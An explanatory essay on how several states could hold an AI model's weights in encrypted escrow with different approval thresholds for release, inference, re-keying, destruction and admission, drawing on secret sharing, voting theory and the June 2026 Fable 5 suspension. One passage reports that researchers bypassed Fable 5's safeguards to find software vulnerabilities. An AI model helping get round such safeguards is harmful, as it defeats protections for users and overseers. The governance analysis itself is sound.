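# Different approval thresholds for different actions on escrowed AI weights

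## What is held in escrow, and what can its members do with it?

In a weight escrow, several parties keep an encrypted copy of an AI model that none of them can open alone. The word comes from property law, where an escrow agent holds money or a deed until the buyer and seller have met agreed conditions. When the parties are states, the usual condition is a threshold, meaning that k of the n members must agree before anything happens.

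Suppose nine states deposit a model and agree that any seven of them can release it. Any three can block a release by refusing, since only six then remain. In general, blocking an action under a k-of-n rule takes at least n − k + 1 members. The nine might also want to let a research hospital query the model, replace the keys after a theft, destroy the whole deposit or admit a tenth state, and they need not require seven votes for each of these.

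### The weights and the key

The model behind a chatbot is a large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until a fairly short program that multiplies and adds them gives useful answers. A trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, take up about two terabytes, which fits on one commercial drive. Anyone with the unencrypted file and enough chips can run the model or change it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that further training on a small amount of data is often enough to adapt a model to malicious purposes, and that methods for making models resist this are still at an early stage.

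Nobody can recall a plaintext copy of the weights, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged. A state that hands back the drive may have kept another copy, and inspecting the returned drive would not show whether it had. A treaty could require the recipient to delete every copy, but the other members would have to take its word that it had done so.

Encryption lets the members control access to the weights by controlling a key. A standard cipher turns the file into what looks like noise, using a 256-bit (32-byte) key regardless of the file's size. There are about 10^77 possible keys, so guessing the right one is infeasible. Each of the nine states can therefore store all two terabytes of the encrypted file and focus almost entirely on protecting the key.

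In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method that hides a key in a curve and gives each member one point on it. This is better than cutting the key into nine pieces, because one lost piece would make the model unreadable for good, and eight states that pooled their pieces would have only about 28 bits left to guess, which a laptop can do quickly.

For example, a secret can be split among three members so that any two can recover it. Say the secret is 7 and all arithmetic is modulo 11, so only the remainder after dividing by 11 counts. A dealer picks a random slope, say 3, which gives the line y = 7 + 3x. The first member gets the value at x = 1, which is 10. The second gets the value at x = 2, which is 13, or 2 modulo 11. The third gets the value at x = 3, which is 16, or 5 modulo 11. The secret is the value at x = 0, which no member receives.

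When the first two members combine their shares, they can work out the line's slope. The line goes from 10 to 2 in one step, a change of −8, which is 3 modulo 11. Going back one step from 10 therefore gives the secret, 7. The first member alone doesn't know the slope. If it were 0, the secret would be 10, if it were 1, the secret would be 9, and so on through all eleven possibilities, which are equally likely. One share therefore carries no information about the secret, however fast the holder's computer is.

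For a threshold of k the dealer replaces the line with a polynomial of degree k − 1,

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹ (mod p),

where s is the key, the other coefficients are random, and p is a prime larger than any possible key. Any k points fix the polynomial and hence s, while k − 1 points leave every value of s open. The nine states would use a polynomial of degree six. Thirty-six different groups of exactly seven could recover the key, and two members could lose their shares or walk out without locking out the rest.

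In this basic form, the dealer knows the key, at least briefly. The developer that trained the model also had the weights in plaintext before any escrow existed, and an escrow controls only the copies held in it.

### Five actions

| Action | What changes hands | Can the members undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Release | One or more recipients get the weights in plaintext | No |
| Inference access | A user gets permission to send inputs and receive outputs; the weights stay where they are | Yes for future queries; the user keeps the outputs already received |
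| Re-keying | Members get new key shares, either for the same key or for a new key and a newly encrypted copy | Only if enough holders of the new shares agree |
| Destruction | Nothing; members erase every encrypted copy, or so many key shares that no quorum is left | No, unless a copy survives elsewhere |
| Admission | A new member gets a key share, a vote or both | In part: the others can end the vote and re-key, but the newcomer keeps whatever it has learned |

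Members can destroy the model by erasing their shares, without deleting the encrypted file. If three of the nine states irretrievably erase their shares, the six that remain are too few to decrypt the model, even if all nine copies of the ciphertext still exist. Erasing eight of those copies would not destroy the model, because the states could still use their shares to decrypt the ninth.

Re-keying covers two operations. The first, resharing, replaces the old shares with new shares of the same key without assembling the key, and can also change the holders or the threshold. The old shares can still be combined, so seven members who secretly kept theirs could recover the key. The second operation encrypts the weights again under a new key. The old shares cannot decrypt the new ciphertext, but they can still decrypt any copy of the old ciphertext that somebody kept. Either way, the members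 rely on old shares or old ciphertext having been erased, which they cannot easily check.

Inference access requires some machine to hold the weights in usable form, because a model cannot normally run while its weights are encrypted. Who controls that machine matters as much as who votes on access to it. Cryptographic methods can compute on encrypted data, but they require a great deal of computation for a large model.

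### Key shares and approval rules

Members can enforce a threshold in two ways. One is to split the key into shares so that seven shares are needed to reconstruct it. This threshold doesn't depend on an official who could be bribed or a software check that could be removed. However, key shares can't by themselves restrict what the key is used for. Once seven members combine their shares, the key opens the file regardless of what they had agreed to use it for.

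An approval rule depends on a person or device that could act at any time but waits for enough signatures. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, gives perhaps the simplest example, a computer system that will not run until several users have entered their passwords. The computer could run the program without the passwords, and anyone with full control of it could delete the check.

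The nine states might give the key to a custodian, or seal it inside attested hardware, meaning a chip that can prove which program it runs and is built to keep secrets from its owner. Such a device could require seven approvals for a release and five for a query. That flexibility is the appeal of approval rules, but it requires trusting the device. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's SGX, a design for sealed areas inside ordinary processors, by measuring side effects of its computations or inducing faults. If a device like that holds a usable key to answer queries, the seven-of-nine split protects the weights only as well as the device does.

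### Why states might want an escrow

One motive is ordinary joint ownership. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) mentions partners who pool data, computing power or researchers and want a share of the profits. It also mentions an AI firm that shares control with an outside party to prove that it complies with a law or norm. For states, the more pressing motive is the fear of being cut off, and June 2026 brought a concrete example.

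On 9 June the US developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners doing defensive cybersecurity work under the name Project Glasswing. Three days later the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent the company an export control directive. The order covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and is quoted in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company disabled both models for all customers because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as Anthropic's *Redeploying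 Fable 5* (2026) later explained.

The trigger was a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. This account comes from Anthropic, which had a large stake in the dispute, but nobody contests how quickly access ended.

Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the suspension. (Hatz, Wan and Andersson Lipcsey, in *Access is Not Safety*, date the lifting to 1 July, but Anthropic's post is dated 30 June, and Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, also reports that the company announced it late that day.) On 30 June Anthropic was still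 working with the government to widen access to Mythos 5 for foreign partners. In its 1 July update, Anthropic said access to both models had been restored, but did not say whether every partner had regained it.

European bodies had particular reason to notice because Anthropic had opened Project Glasswing to them only on 2 June, according to Hatz and colleagues. The EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO were among those admitted. RUSI concludes that allied users can lose access to a frontier model overnight if the US government wishes.

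In June, one government was enough to end access. If nine states had held the model in escrow under a seven-of-nine rule for both inference and release, it would have taken three of them to block a request. This assumes that the developer had deposited the model, which a company has little commercial reason to do, and that the members had their own hardware to run it on. Key shares would not provide that hardware, and Hatz and colleagues estimate that Europe has about a tenth of the operational AI computing power of the United States.

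Even a government that resents the June cut-off has grounds to be wary of release. While the models were offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, and reports that it blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The repair could reach every user because none of them held the weights. They had only inference access, through Anthropic's own services or the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A state with the plaintext weights could have run the model without the classifier.

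### Proposals so far

A jointly built model is the most direct political answer to dependence on foreign providers. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) put the US share of global AI computing capacity at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 and the EU's at 5. Without a joint model, they argue, mid-sized economies must either depend on systems that a foreign provider can restrict or switch off, or do without them and fall behind. They propose a partnership that pools chips, researchers and data and guarantees its members access to the result. Members would need a way to enforce that guarantee if the host government changed its mind. Escrow might provide one, though this is an inference from the proposal and not part of it.

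A partnership also has to decide where its weights go. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketches a US-led project with two options. Users in every participating country could query the model at a central site, or the project could securely transfer the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each country, which would adapt the model and offer access at home. Inspectors would check that licensees did not copy the weights or train them further in dangerous ways. Belfield compares this to an enrichment plant that ships low-enriched uranium to power stations under international inspection. The comparison is weakest on detecting copies, which matters most for escrow, because copying a file doesn't leave a shortfall in the accounts as diverting uranium does. If the licensees can read the weights, the transfer releases them from escrow, and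 the partnership must rely on inspection instead of a key to control their use.

Belfield also considers three ways such a project might vote: by consensus, which would take nine of nine members in the running example; by simple majority, which would take five of nine; or with votes weighted partly by funding. In Belfield's view, all three risk deadlock or the United States being outvoted, so it is more likely that the United States would decide and consult the others. This raises serious doubt about any escrow in which the United States is an equal member.

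Two technical proposals come closer to shared custody. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) describe "model locking", in which AI chips encrypt the weights during training so the finished model cannot be used outside authorised hardware until an oversight body issues a decryption key. In a more advanced version, several parties would have to authorise release jointly. Locking the weights from the start would deal with the stray unencrypted copies that can remain when weights are deposited only after training. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that it would not stop the laboratory that trained the model from misusing it on its own authorised chips. They also estimate that the secure processors it needs are one to five years of research away.

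The other proposal divides the model itself instead of a key. In *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting*, Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) suggested giving each party some of the weights. To test how well this protects the model, they measured how much training an attacker would need to restore its original performance, given part of the trained model and all of its training data or simulator. In tests on image recognition and video-game-like environments, the difficulty depended less on how many weights were missing than on their type and position in the network. Recovery was harder for the game-playing systems because the attacker lacked the record of play from the original training. Under Shamir's scheme, six shares of a seven-of-nine key don't help an attacker recover the key, but having a large part of a split model reduces the training needed to recover the rest, by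 an amount its owners have to estimate by experiment.

No group of states is known to run any of these arrangements. Ansari considers a related idea, in which several governments must give cryptographic approval before a large training run can begin. Ansari finds no prototype and rates the idea speculative, with open questions about who would manage the keys and what should happen when a signatory does not answer. The closest published design to an escrow with separate thresholds is a 2025 proposal for updating the rules that AI chips enforce, which does not cover stored weights. The nine-state escrow is therefore hypothetical, and so far only its release threshold has been set, at seven.

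## Why might one threshold not suit every action?

The nine states could apply their seven-vote rule to every action, but a vote can go wrong in two ways. The members may approve something they should have refused, such as a release to a government that will leak the weights, or block something they should have approved, such as new key shares after a theft. A higher threshold makes wrongful approval rarer and wrongful blocking more common. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) models this trade-off for a committee whose members judge each proposal separately and vote yes or no.

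### The two errors for nine members

Suppose each member approves a bad request with probability a, and fails to approve a good one with probability b, through misjudgement or absence. If the members err independently, the chance that at least k of n approve a bad request is

A(k) = Σ C(n, j) aʲ (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members from n. A good request fails if at least n − k + 1 members refuse or don't answer, which has probability

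B(k) = Σ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from n − k + 1 to n.

This example uses illustrative values of a = 0.1 and b = 0.2. Under the seven-vote rule, a bad request passes if it gets seven, eight or nine mistaken approvals. The probability of exactly seven is 36 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9², or about 2.9 in a million, and the other two cases add very little.

| Threshold (k of 9) | Wrongful approval | Wrongful blocking | Cost ratio at which this threshold is best |
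|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.3% | 0.03% | 0.002 to 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.06 to 2.2 |
| 5 | 0.09% | 2% | 2.2 to 80 |
| 6 | 0.006% | 9% | 80 to 2,900 |
| 7 | 0.0003% | 26% | 2,900 to 104,000 |
| 8 | 0.000008% | 56% | 104,000 to 3.7 million |
| 9 | 0.0000001% | 87% | above 3.7 million |

The last column uses the formula for expected loss, B(k) + κA(k), from Li and Hai (2026), *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. κ is the loss from a wrongful approval divided by the loss from a wrongful block, multiplied by the odds that a request is bad. If good and bad requests are equally common, κ is the ratio of the two losses.

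When one member switches from refusal to approval, the odds that the request is good rise by a factor of (0.8 / 0.1) × (0.9 / 0.2) = 36. The cost ratio therefore has to grow 36-fold before one more vote is worth requiring. Seven is the best threshold only if a wrongful approval costs at least 2,900 times as much as a wrongful block. That is plausible for releasing a dangerous model, but much less so for a hospital's queries. If the two errors cost the same, four votes are best, and a seven-vote rule raises the expected loss about 23-fold. (Four votes would let two separate groups approve incompatible orders, which the formula ignores. Five is the lowest threshold that prevents this.)

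These figures depend heavily on states voting independently, which they do not. If three of the nine are allies who always vote alike, the chance of a wrongful approval under the seven-vote rule rises more than fortyfold, to 0.013 per cent, while the chance of a wrongful block rises only from 26 to 28 per cent. Li and Hai show that as the correlation between votes approaches its maximum, every threshold performs like a single member. In this example, that would mean 10 per cent wrongful approvals and 20 per cent wrongful blocks, whatever the threshold.

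They also tested the effect on 174,384 votes by 28 language models, which judged claims, mathematical solutions, computer code and answers to factual questions. Allowing for correlated errors changed the best threshold in about 41 per cent of cases, but roughly four-fifths of the improvement over simple majority came from weighing how bad each of the two errors would be, and the rest from modelling the correlation. Governments may err in different patterns, but one of the theoretical results applies to them too. If members err together more often on bad requests than on good ones, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than a divided vote. For example, nine members might all approve a request quickly because they relied on the same mistaken intelligence report.

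### Reversibility and urgency

Escrow members who refuse to release the weights can vote again later, but they cannot undo a release. In *Brexit*, Moldovanu and Rosar (2021) model this asymmetry with a large electorate that votes repeatedly on whether to leave a union. In their model, simple majority is best if voters can reverse either choice. If leaving is final, a simple majority too easily gives up the option of deciding later. Voters may even leave quickly when all of them would be better off never leaving, because each expects the others to vote to leave soon anyway and sees little point in holding out. Requiring a high enough supermajority prevents this. Escrow members could reason the same way about a release they think is inevitable.

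Moldovanu and Rosar also find that setting the threshold too low can lead to far greater losses than setting it too high. The same is true in the nine-state figures. With a cost ratio of 10,000, the best threshold is seven votes, and a five-vote rule has about ten times the expected loss of a nine-vote rule.

Messner and Polborn (2012), in *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules*, calculate how the option to wait changes the best voting rule. In their model, voters can adopt a project now or decide later, when they know more about how it will affect them. If gains and losses balance on average, a simple majority is best when the decision cannot wait, but a threshold between 7/11 (about 64 per cent) and two-thirds is best when it can. For nine voters this means six votes, one fewer than the escrow requires for release.

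If voters have some chance of undoing the project later, the best majority is if anything slightly higher, somewhere between 7/11 and three-quarters. This seems to conflict with the finding that a simple majority suits reversible choices, but Messner and Polborn require the same supermajority to end a project as to start it, while voters in the reversible version of the Brexit model decide afresh each time. Inference access is technically easy to reverse, but it would be politically hard to reverse if seven states had to agree to end it as well as to grant it, because any three could then keep it running.

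Urgency favours a lower threshold. *On the Optimal Majority Rule* models a committee that considers a series of proposals and finds that requiring unanimity causes excessive delay, while requiring too small a majority lets poor proposals pass. An emergency also leaves less time to reach everyone. Suppose a theft is discovered at night, and the chance that each member misses or wrongly refuses a good request doubles from 20 to 40 per cent. A seven-vote rule would then block a justified re-keying 77 per cent of the time, a five-vote rule 27 per cent and a three-vote rule 2.5 per cent.

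The five actions differ on all of these scales:

| Action | Cost of approving wrongly | Cost of blocking wrongly | Urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Recipients have the weights for good | The requester waits or goes without | Usually low |
| Inference access | Harmful answers until members end access | Lost use of the model | Varies with the request |
| Re-keying | Shares may go to the wrong holders | A thief can go on collecting shares that still work | High after a theft |
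| Destruction | Members lose their copy for good | A model they no longer want to exist stays in storage | High if a thief is close to a quorum |
| Admission | The newcomer may misuse its vote or share | The candidate waits | Usually low |

All the considerations favour a high threshold for release. Inference access needs less caution as long as the weights stay sealed and members can cut the user off. The right threshold for destruction is less clear, because destruction is as final as release but mostly harms the members themselves, and delay could let a thief take the model. The risks of re-keying and admission depend on what the new holders can do next, including whether they could use their shares to obtain a release.

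### Two costs of collective decisions

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued more broadly for requiring different majorities for different activities. They ask which voting rules a self-interested person would choose before knowing which side of future votes they will be on. In chapter 6, they compare two costs. External costs are the losses the person suffers from other people's decisions. These fall as more people have to agree, and reach zero under unanimity, because the person can then veto anything harmful. Decision costs are the time and bargaining needed to reach agreement, and they rise with the number of people required. The best rule for an activity is the one that minimizes the sum of the two costs.

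Decision costs rise especially steeply near unanimity. If seven of the nine states must agree and six already do, a state that demands large concessions for the seventh vote can be replaced by either of the other two. If all nine must agree, no state can be replaced, so every state can demand large concessions. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a later chapter, points out that decision costs alone would favour letting one person decide everything.

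External costs vary with the activity, so the best majority does too. Buchanan and Tullock distinguish decisions that alter property and other individual rights from the ordinary business of government. When a decision could take away someone's property, that person may accept long and expensive bargaining in return for something close to a veto. For example, a city might require near-consensus among neighbours before changing the permitted use of a plot of land. For most public services the possible loss is smaller, so a less demanding rule is better overall because it requires less bargaining. Releasing the weights looks more like the property decisions, and routine inference access more like public services, though an escrow differs greatly from the municipal cases Buchanan and Tullock had in mind.

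*The ambiguity of determining the optimal majority* (2026) objects that their argument relies on an unstated assumption about the shape of the total-cost curve. Without that assumption, the rule with the lowest total cost may be unanimity or no collective decision, or several majorities may tie for the lowest. Messner and Polborn describe a different reply from 1998, in which Joel Guttman argued that unanimity rejects many projects that are worthwhile overall but harm somebody. Counting both wrong rejections and wrong approvals, Guttman found simple majority best when the possible gains and losses are symmetric.

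The assumption of uncertainty about the future is probably the bigger problem for an escrow among states. Buchanan and Tullock concede that their analysis has little relevance where lasting coalitions are predictable and one has a clear advantage from the start. A state with leading AI companies already knows that it will rarely need the escrow's weights, while a state without such companies knows that it might need them. Each would press for the thresholds that suit it, and the thresholds they agreed on might depend more on bargaining power than on any calculation of costs.

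### The case for one number

If thresholds differ, members will argue about which one applies. Messner and Polborn calculate that the best majority varies from project to project, but they assume a single rule for all projects because rules that depended on the project would "unavoidably lead to conflicts of interpretation". They also show that separate thresholds for early and late votes would do better than any single threshold. But they doubt separate thresholds would usually work in practice, because nobody could settle objectively whether a proposal was new or an old one under another name.

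The European Union has had this kind of dispute over Russian assets. From 2022, all 27 member states had to agree every six months to keep the Russian central bank's assets frozen. On 12 December 2025 the EU's Council, where the governments vote, adopted the freeze under Article 122 of an EU treaty. This article covers economic difficulties and requires only a qualified majority, which depends on both the number of states and their populations. Verfassungsblog (2025) notes that the important change was to the legal basis, not the freeze itself. Kreilinger (2025) writes in *Article 122 TFEU* that the switch removed the veto of states such as Hungary and Slovakia. Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, called the switch unlawful. Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta reportedly stated on record that it should not set a precedent for avoiding unanimity.

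A ban on Russian gas led to a similar argument. The European Commission treated the ban as trade policy, which needs a qualified majority, rather than as a foreign policy sanction, which would have needed unanimity. Viktor Szép, a scholar of European law, told the German broadcaster DW that Hungary might have a chance of winning its case against the ban. Still, some would say the flexibility in both cases was worth the lawsuit, because one government could have ended the asset freeze at the next renewal if every decision had needed unanimity.

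An escrow would have its own borderline cases. Suppose inference access needs five votes and release needs seven, and a member asks to run the model on sealed hardware on its own territory. The member's allies would call this inference access, while its rivals would call it release because the member would hold the machine and might break it open. If both actions needed the same number of votes, the label would not affect whether the request passed.

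A single threshold is also easier to explain to a parliament and to audit. Inspectors would have one rule to check, instead of five rules and the software or officials that sort requests between them. Attackers would also have no action to target that needs fewer approvals than the rest. If five members can re-key the escrow and the new shares let their holders release the weights, an attacker needs to win over only five. Requiring seven votes for every action would prevent this, provided that no device or custodian can open the weights with fewer approvals.

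A single threshold must be high enough for the most dangerous action, which makes it higher than the other actions need. On the illustrative figures, requiring seven votes for every action would block about a quarter of justified requests, and three-quarters in the night-time emergency. Requiring five would prevent most of that blocking in ordinary times, but would make a wrongful release about 300 times as likely.

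Separate thresholds are worth the trouble when a mistake would be far worse for some actions than for others and members can easily tell the actions apart, as they probably can with answering a query and erasing the model. Given the factor of 36, modest differences in how bad a mistake would be probably don't justify even one extra vote, so five actions might need only two or three different thresholds. The case for a single threshold is stronger where the line between two actions is unclear or one makes the other possible. Re-keying and admission, for example, can make release possible by changing who holds the shares.

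## Which thresholds can cryptography enforce by itself?

Suppose the nine states want seven votes for a release, five for inference access and nine for admitting a member, but have no device or official they all trust to count the votes. They have only the encrypted file and a key split seven-of-nine.

### One key, one threshold

Once seven states rebuild the key and decrypt the weights, the written rules can't stop them from handing the file to one government or running the model on their own chips. They can also encrypt the weights under a new key, share that key with anyone they like and leave out the other two states. The nine-vote rule for admission doesn't prevent this, because the seven don't need the other two shares.

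Six states cannot do any of this. They cannot run the model, even though the agreement requires only five votes for inference. They cannot make a share for a tenth state either, because a new share is another point on the same curve, and it takes seven points to determine the curve. One state could secretly give an outsider a copy of its own share, but the copy would not count as an additional point toward the seven.

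Without a trusted device, release, inference, re-keying and admission all have the same effective threshold, k. If the agreement sets a lower threshold for one of these actions, the smaller group has permission to take it but cannot do so. If the agreement sets a higher threshold, it relies on any k members not to act without the additional approvals.

### Destruction and the n + 1 rule

Destruction depends on how many shares remain. The key cannot be rebuilt once fewer than k of the n shares are left, so the smallest group that can destroy the escrow by erasing its shares has n − k + 1 members, provided that no other copy of the key exists. A group of the same size can block reconstruction by withholding its shares, but unlike erasure, this can be reversed later.

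The thresholds for release and destruction add up to k + (n − k + 1) = n + 1. For nine members the total is always ten:

| Members needed to release | Members needed to destroy | Shares the escrow can safely lose |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 |

Each extra vote required for release reduces by one the number of votes needed to destroy the weights. If release requires every state's vote, any one state could destroy a two-terabyte model by deleting its share of about 32 bytes.

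The key can be split in a way that gives some members more power than others. For example, the states could require seven shares for a release, including the share held by the data centre's host. In general, a group can destroy the escrow if and only if the members outside it cannot release the weights. In this example, any three states can destroy it, and so can the host alone. The same is true of any member whose consent is required for every release.

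*Secret sharing and duality* (Csirmaz, 2019) gives the formal version. The groups that can recover a secret form its access structure. The dual access structure consists of every group whose complement (everyone outside it) cannot recover the secret, and taking the dual twice gives back the original. The paper calls a scheme perfect if every group either can work out the secret or learns nothing about it, so no group can use the secret without being able to learn it.

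Splitting the key unequally among n members cannot raise the sum of the release and destruction thresholds above n + 1 either. Let r be the size of the smallest group that can release the weights. No group of r − 1 members can release them, so the other n − r + 1 members can destroy the escrow by erasing their shares. The smallest group that can destroy it therefore has at most n − r + 1 members, and adding r gives at most n + 1. Nine states cannot require seven votes for release and five for destruction by splitting one key, because those thresholds add up to twelve and the limit is ten.

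### Separate keys

A separate inference key with a lower threshold also lowers the threshold for release if running the model requires decrypting the weights. Suppose the states split one key so that any seven of the nine can release the weights, and another so that any five can run inference. The inference key must also decrypt the weights, and the five states that use it can keep what they decrypt, so the effective threshold for release drops from seven to five.

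The states could instead encrypt a single file with both keys, one layer over the other, so that a group needs both keys to read it. This raises the threshold for inference to seven. Three states can then make the weights unreadable by erasing their shares, whereas five must do so if there are two separately encrypted copies. In both cases, the thresholds for inference and destruction still add up to ten.

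Separate keys do work for separate files. The states could encrypt a smaller, weaker model with a five-of-nine key and the full model with a seven-of-nine key. Five states could then run the weaker model without learning anything about the full model's key. They could also keep the weaker model's weights permanently, so this only makes sense for a model that the members are willing to see released on five votes.

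With two keys, each member would normally hold two shares. *Multi-Use Multi-Secret Sharing Scheme for General Access Structure* (Roy and Adhikari, 2014) reduces this to one share, while giving each secret its own list of groups that can recover it. A dealer gives each member a random number as their share. To help recover a secret, a member sends a hash of that number combined with labels for the secret and the group. A hash is a scrambled value that is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. For each group on the list, the dealer draws a new polynomial through the secret and publishes corrections that turn the members' hashes into points on it. Someone who collects the hashes cannot reuse them for a different secret, as they could in some earlier schemes.

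For a seven-of-nine rule, the dealer would list 36 groups and publish 252 corrections. A five-of-nine rule would take 126 groups and 630 corrections. If three states then erased their numbers, the seven-of-nine secret would be permanently lost, but the remaining six states could still recover the five-of-nine secret.

This scheme works well for managing keys to several files, but it doesn't separate two uses of the same file. If both secrets unlock the same weights, the lower threshold applies. The scheme also depends on the dealer, who knows every secret and can add new qualifying groups without changing anyone's share. A dealer who keeps that information is in effect a custodian and could release the weights without any votes.

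### Backup shares

States that like the seven-vote release rule may still worry that three of them can destroy the model. They could compute two more points on the curve and leave these backups with an outside depositary. Destroying the model would then take five states, because if only four erased their shares, the other five could rebuild the key with the two backups.

The depositary could also give those two shares to any five states that wanted a release. In general, each backup share adds one to the number of states needed for destruction and, if the depositary helps, subtracts one from the number needed for release. The states get the thresholds of seven and five they wanted only if the depositary, an institution, enforces an approval rule by contributing its shares after a loss and refusing at all other times.

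Feng and Zhang (2023), in *An Efficient Method for Realizing Contractions of Access Structures in Cloud Storage*, deliberately use the same effect to let smaller groups of cloud servers recover data as it becomes less sensitive with age. The owner closes some servers and passes their shares to the rest, so fewer of the remaining servers are needed. In the escrow, if two states left and published their shares, any five of the remaining seven could release the weights.

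Storing backups with other members can do even more damage. Suppose the states form a ring and each also keeps a copy of the next state's share. Four non-adjacent states would hold eight different shares between them, so release would take four states instead of seven. Four adjacent states could still destroy the key. A state can safely keep a second copy of its own share in another vault, but that protects only against accidents, since the state can deliberately erase both copies.

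### Running the model on shares

Secure multi-party computation looks more promising because the members can run the model without decrypting the weights. They split each weight into shares and calculate with those shares.

In the earlier example, a line modulo 11 splits the number 7 into the shares 10, 2 and 5. If 7 is a weight and the user's input is 4, the line y = 4 + 2x splits the input into 6, 8 and 10. To multiply the weight by the input, each member multiplies its own two shares, giving 60, 16 and 50, or 5, 5 and 6 modulo 11. Multiplying two lines gives a parabola, which takes three points to determine instead of two. Its value at x = 0 is 3 × 5 − 3 × 5 + 6 = 6, which is correct because 7 × 4 = 28, or 6 modulo 11.

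Any two members could have recovered the weight, but it took three to multiply with it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Computation Protocols for Deep Learning*, state that with polynomials of degree d, d + 1 shares recover the secret, while their multiplication method needs at least 2d + 1 parties. With nine states, the degree could be at most four, so any five could recover the weights but all nine would have to help run the model. Requiring seven of the nine to recover the weights would mean using degree six, and running the model would then take thirteen states. Inference and release do get different thresholds this way, but inference gets the higher one, when release should.

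If the members prepare shares of random products in advance, a technique Donald Beaver published in 1991, d + 1 of them can multiply without the extra parties. This lowers the threshold for inference to the threshold for release, but no further.

Cryptography alone probably cannot let fewer states query the model than release its weights. If five states can answer queries without outside help, they can copy all their shares to one computer and do all five parts of the calculation there, which gives them a working copy of the model. With Shamir shares, they can also recover the weights themselves, because enough points to do the calculation are enough to determine every polynomial. Martic and colleagues note that the secrecy guarantee of multi-party computation holds only if the parties do not collude. This is a serious limitation for an escrow, because a release threshold is meant to limit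 what colluding members can do.

Joint computation would still be useful. Seven states could answer a hospital's query without any machine holding the plaintext weights, so a thief would have to break into several sites, and no decrypted copy would remain afterwards. However, the same seven states could also release the model.

An outside operator could separate the two thresholds. For each weight, the states would choose a random number, called a mask, and subtract it from the weight. Either the masked weights or the masks alone would look like noise. The states would split the masked weights so that any five of the nine states could recover them, and the masks so that any seven could. The operator would get a full copy of the masks. Five states and the operator could then run the model jointly, while seven states could release it without the operator. This arrangement follows from standard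 secret sharing, not from a published escrow design.

Unlike a custodian who has the key, this operator learns nothing alone. But the operator and any five states could recover the weights by combining their files, so the seven-vote rule depends on the operator refusing to do this. The five states must also keep the masked weights in shares while they calculate. If they assembled the shares on one server, its owner would from then on need only the operator's help to recover the weights. Destruction also works differently, because if three states erased their shares, the operator would still have its copy of the masks.

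### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted answer without the key. Most of the recent systems that apply it to language models protect the user's prompt. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (2026), by Fan, Chen and colleagues, the server holds the weights in plaintext, and the design does not protect them. A hospital could use such a system to hide its questions from the state running the model, but that state would already have the weights.

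An escrow would also need to encrypt the weights. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* suggests encrypting a model so that reading its outputs requires the private keys of all parties. In a threshold version, any state could compute on the encrypted weights, and a large enough group of members would jointly decrypt only the output. But the output and the weights are encrypted under the same key, so any group that can decrypt the output can also decrypt the weights.

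Using a different key for answers doesn't solve this. Homomorphic schemes can use a switching key to convert encrypted data from one key to another without decrypting it. Suppose the weights are encrypted under a seven-of-nine key, and a switching key converts answers to a five-of-nine key. Anyone with the switching key could also convert the encrypted weights, and five states could then read them.

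Before helping to decrypt an answer, each member who follows the rules can repeat the calculation and check that the result is an answer and not a disguised copy of the weights. This check defeats a trick by one member, but not collusion among a group large enough to decrypt on its own.

Program obfuscation could separate the thresholds in theory. It would turn the model into a program that anyone could run on a query with five valid signatures, but nobody could extract the weights from it. Known general-purpose constructions are far too slow for a neural network of useful size.

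### The cost of computing on hidden weights

Even where joint computation provides the right protection, it is very slow. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems that use multi-party computation, homomorphic encryption or related methods. The largest model run under conventional versions of these methods had 13 billion weights, a record that had stood since 2024, while some ordinary models had passed a trillion.

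They also estimated the cost of larger models from the published results of four systems, called SIGMA, PUMA, BumbleBee and NEXUS. The times below are for a single token, which is a word or part of a word:

| Method | 7–13 billion weights (published) | 70 billion (projected) | 405 billion (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two parties and a dealer (SIGMA) | 23–38 seconds | 2 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Three parties (PUMA) | 164 seconds | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours |
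| Two parties, mixed methods (BumbleBee) | 14 minutes | 2.3 hours | 13 hours |
| Homomorphic encryption, one query (NEXUS) | 28 minutes | 4 hours | 23 hours |

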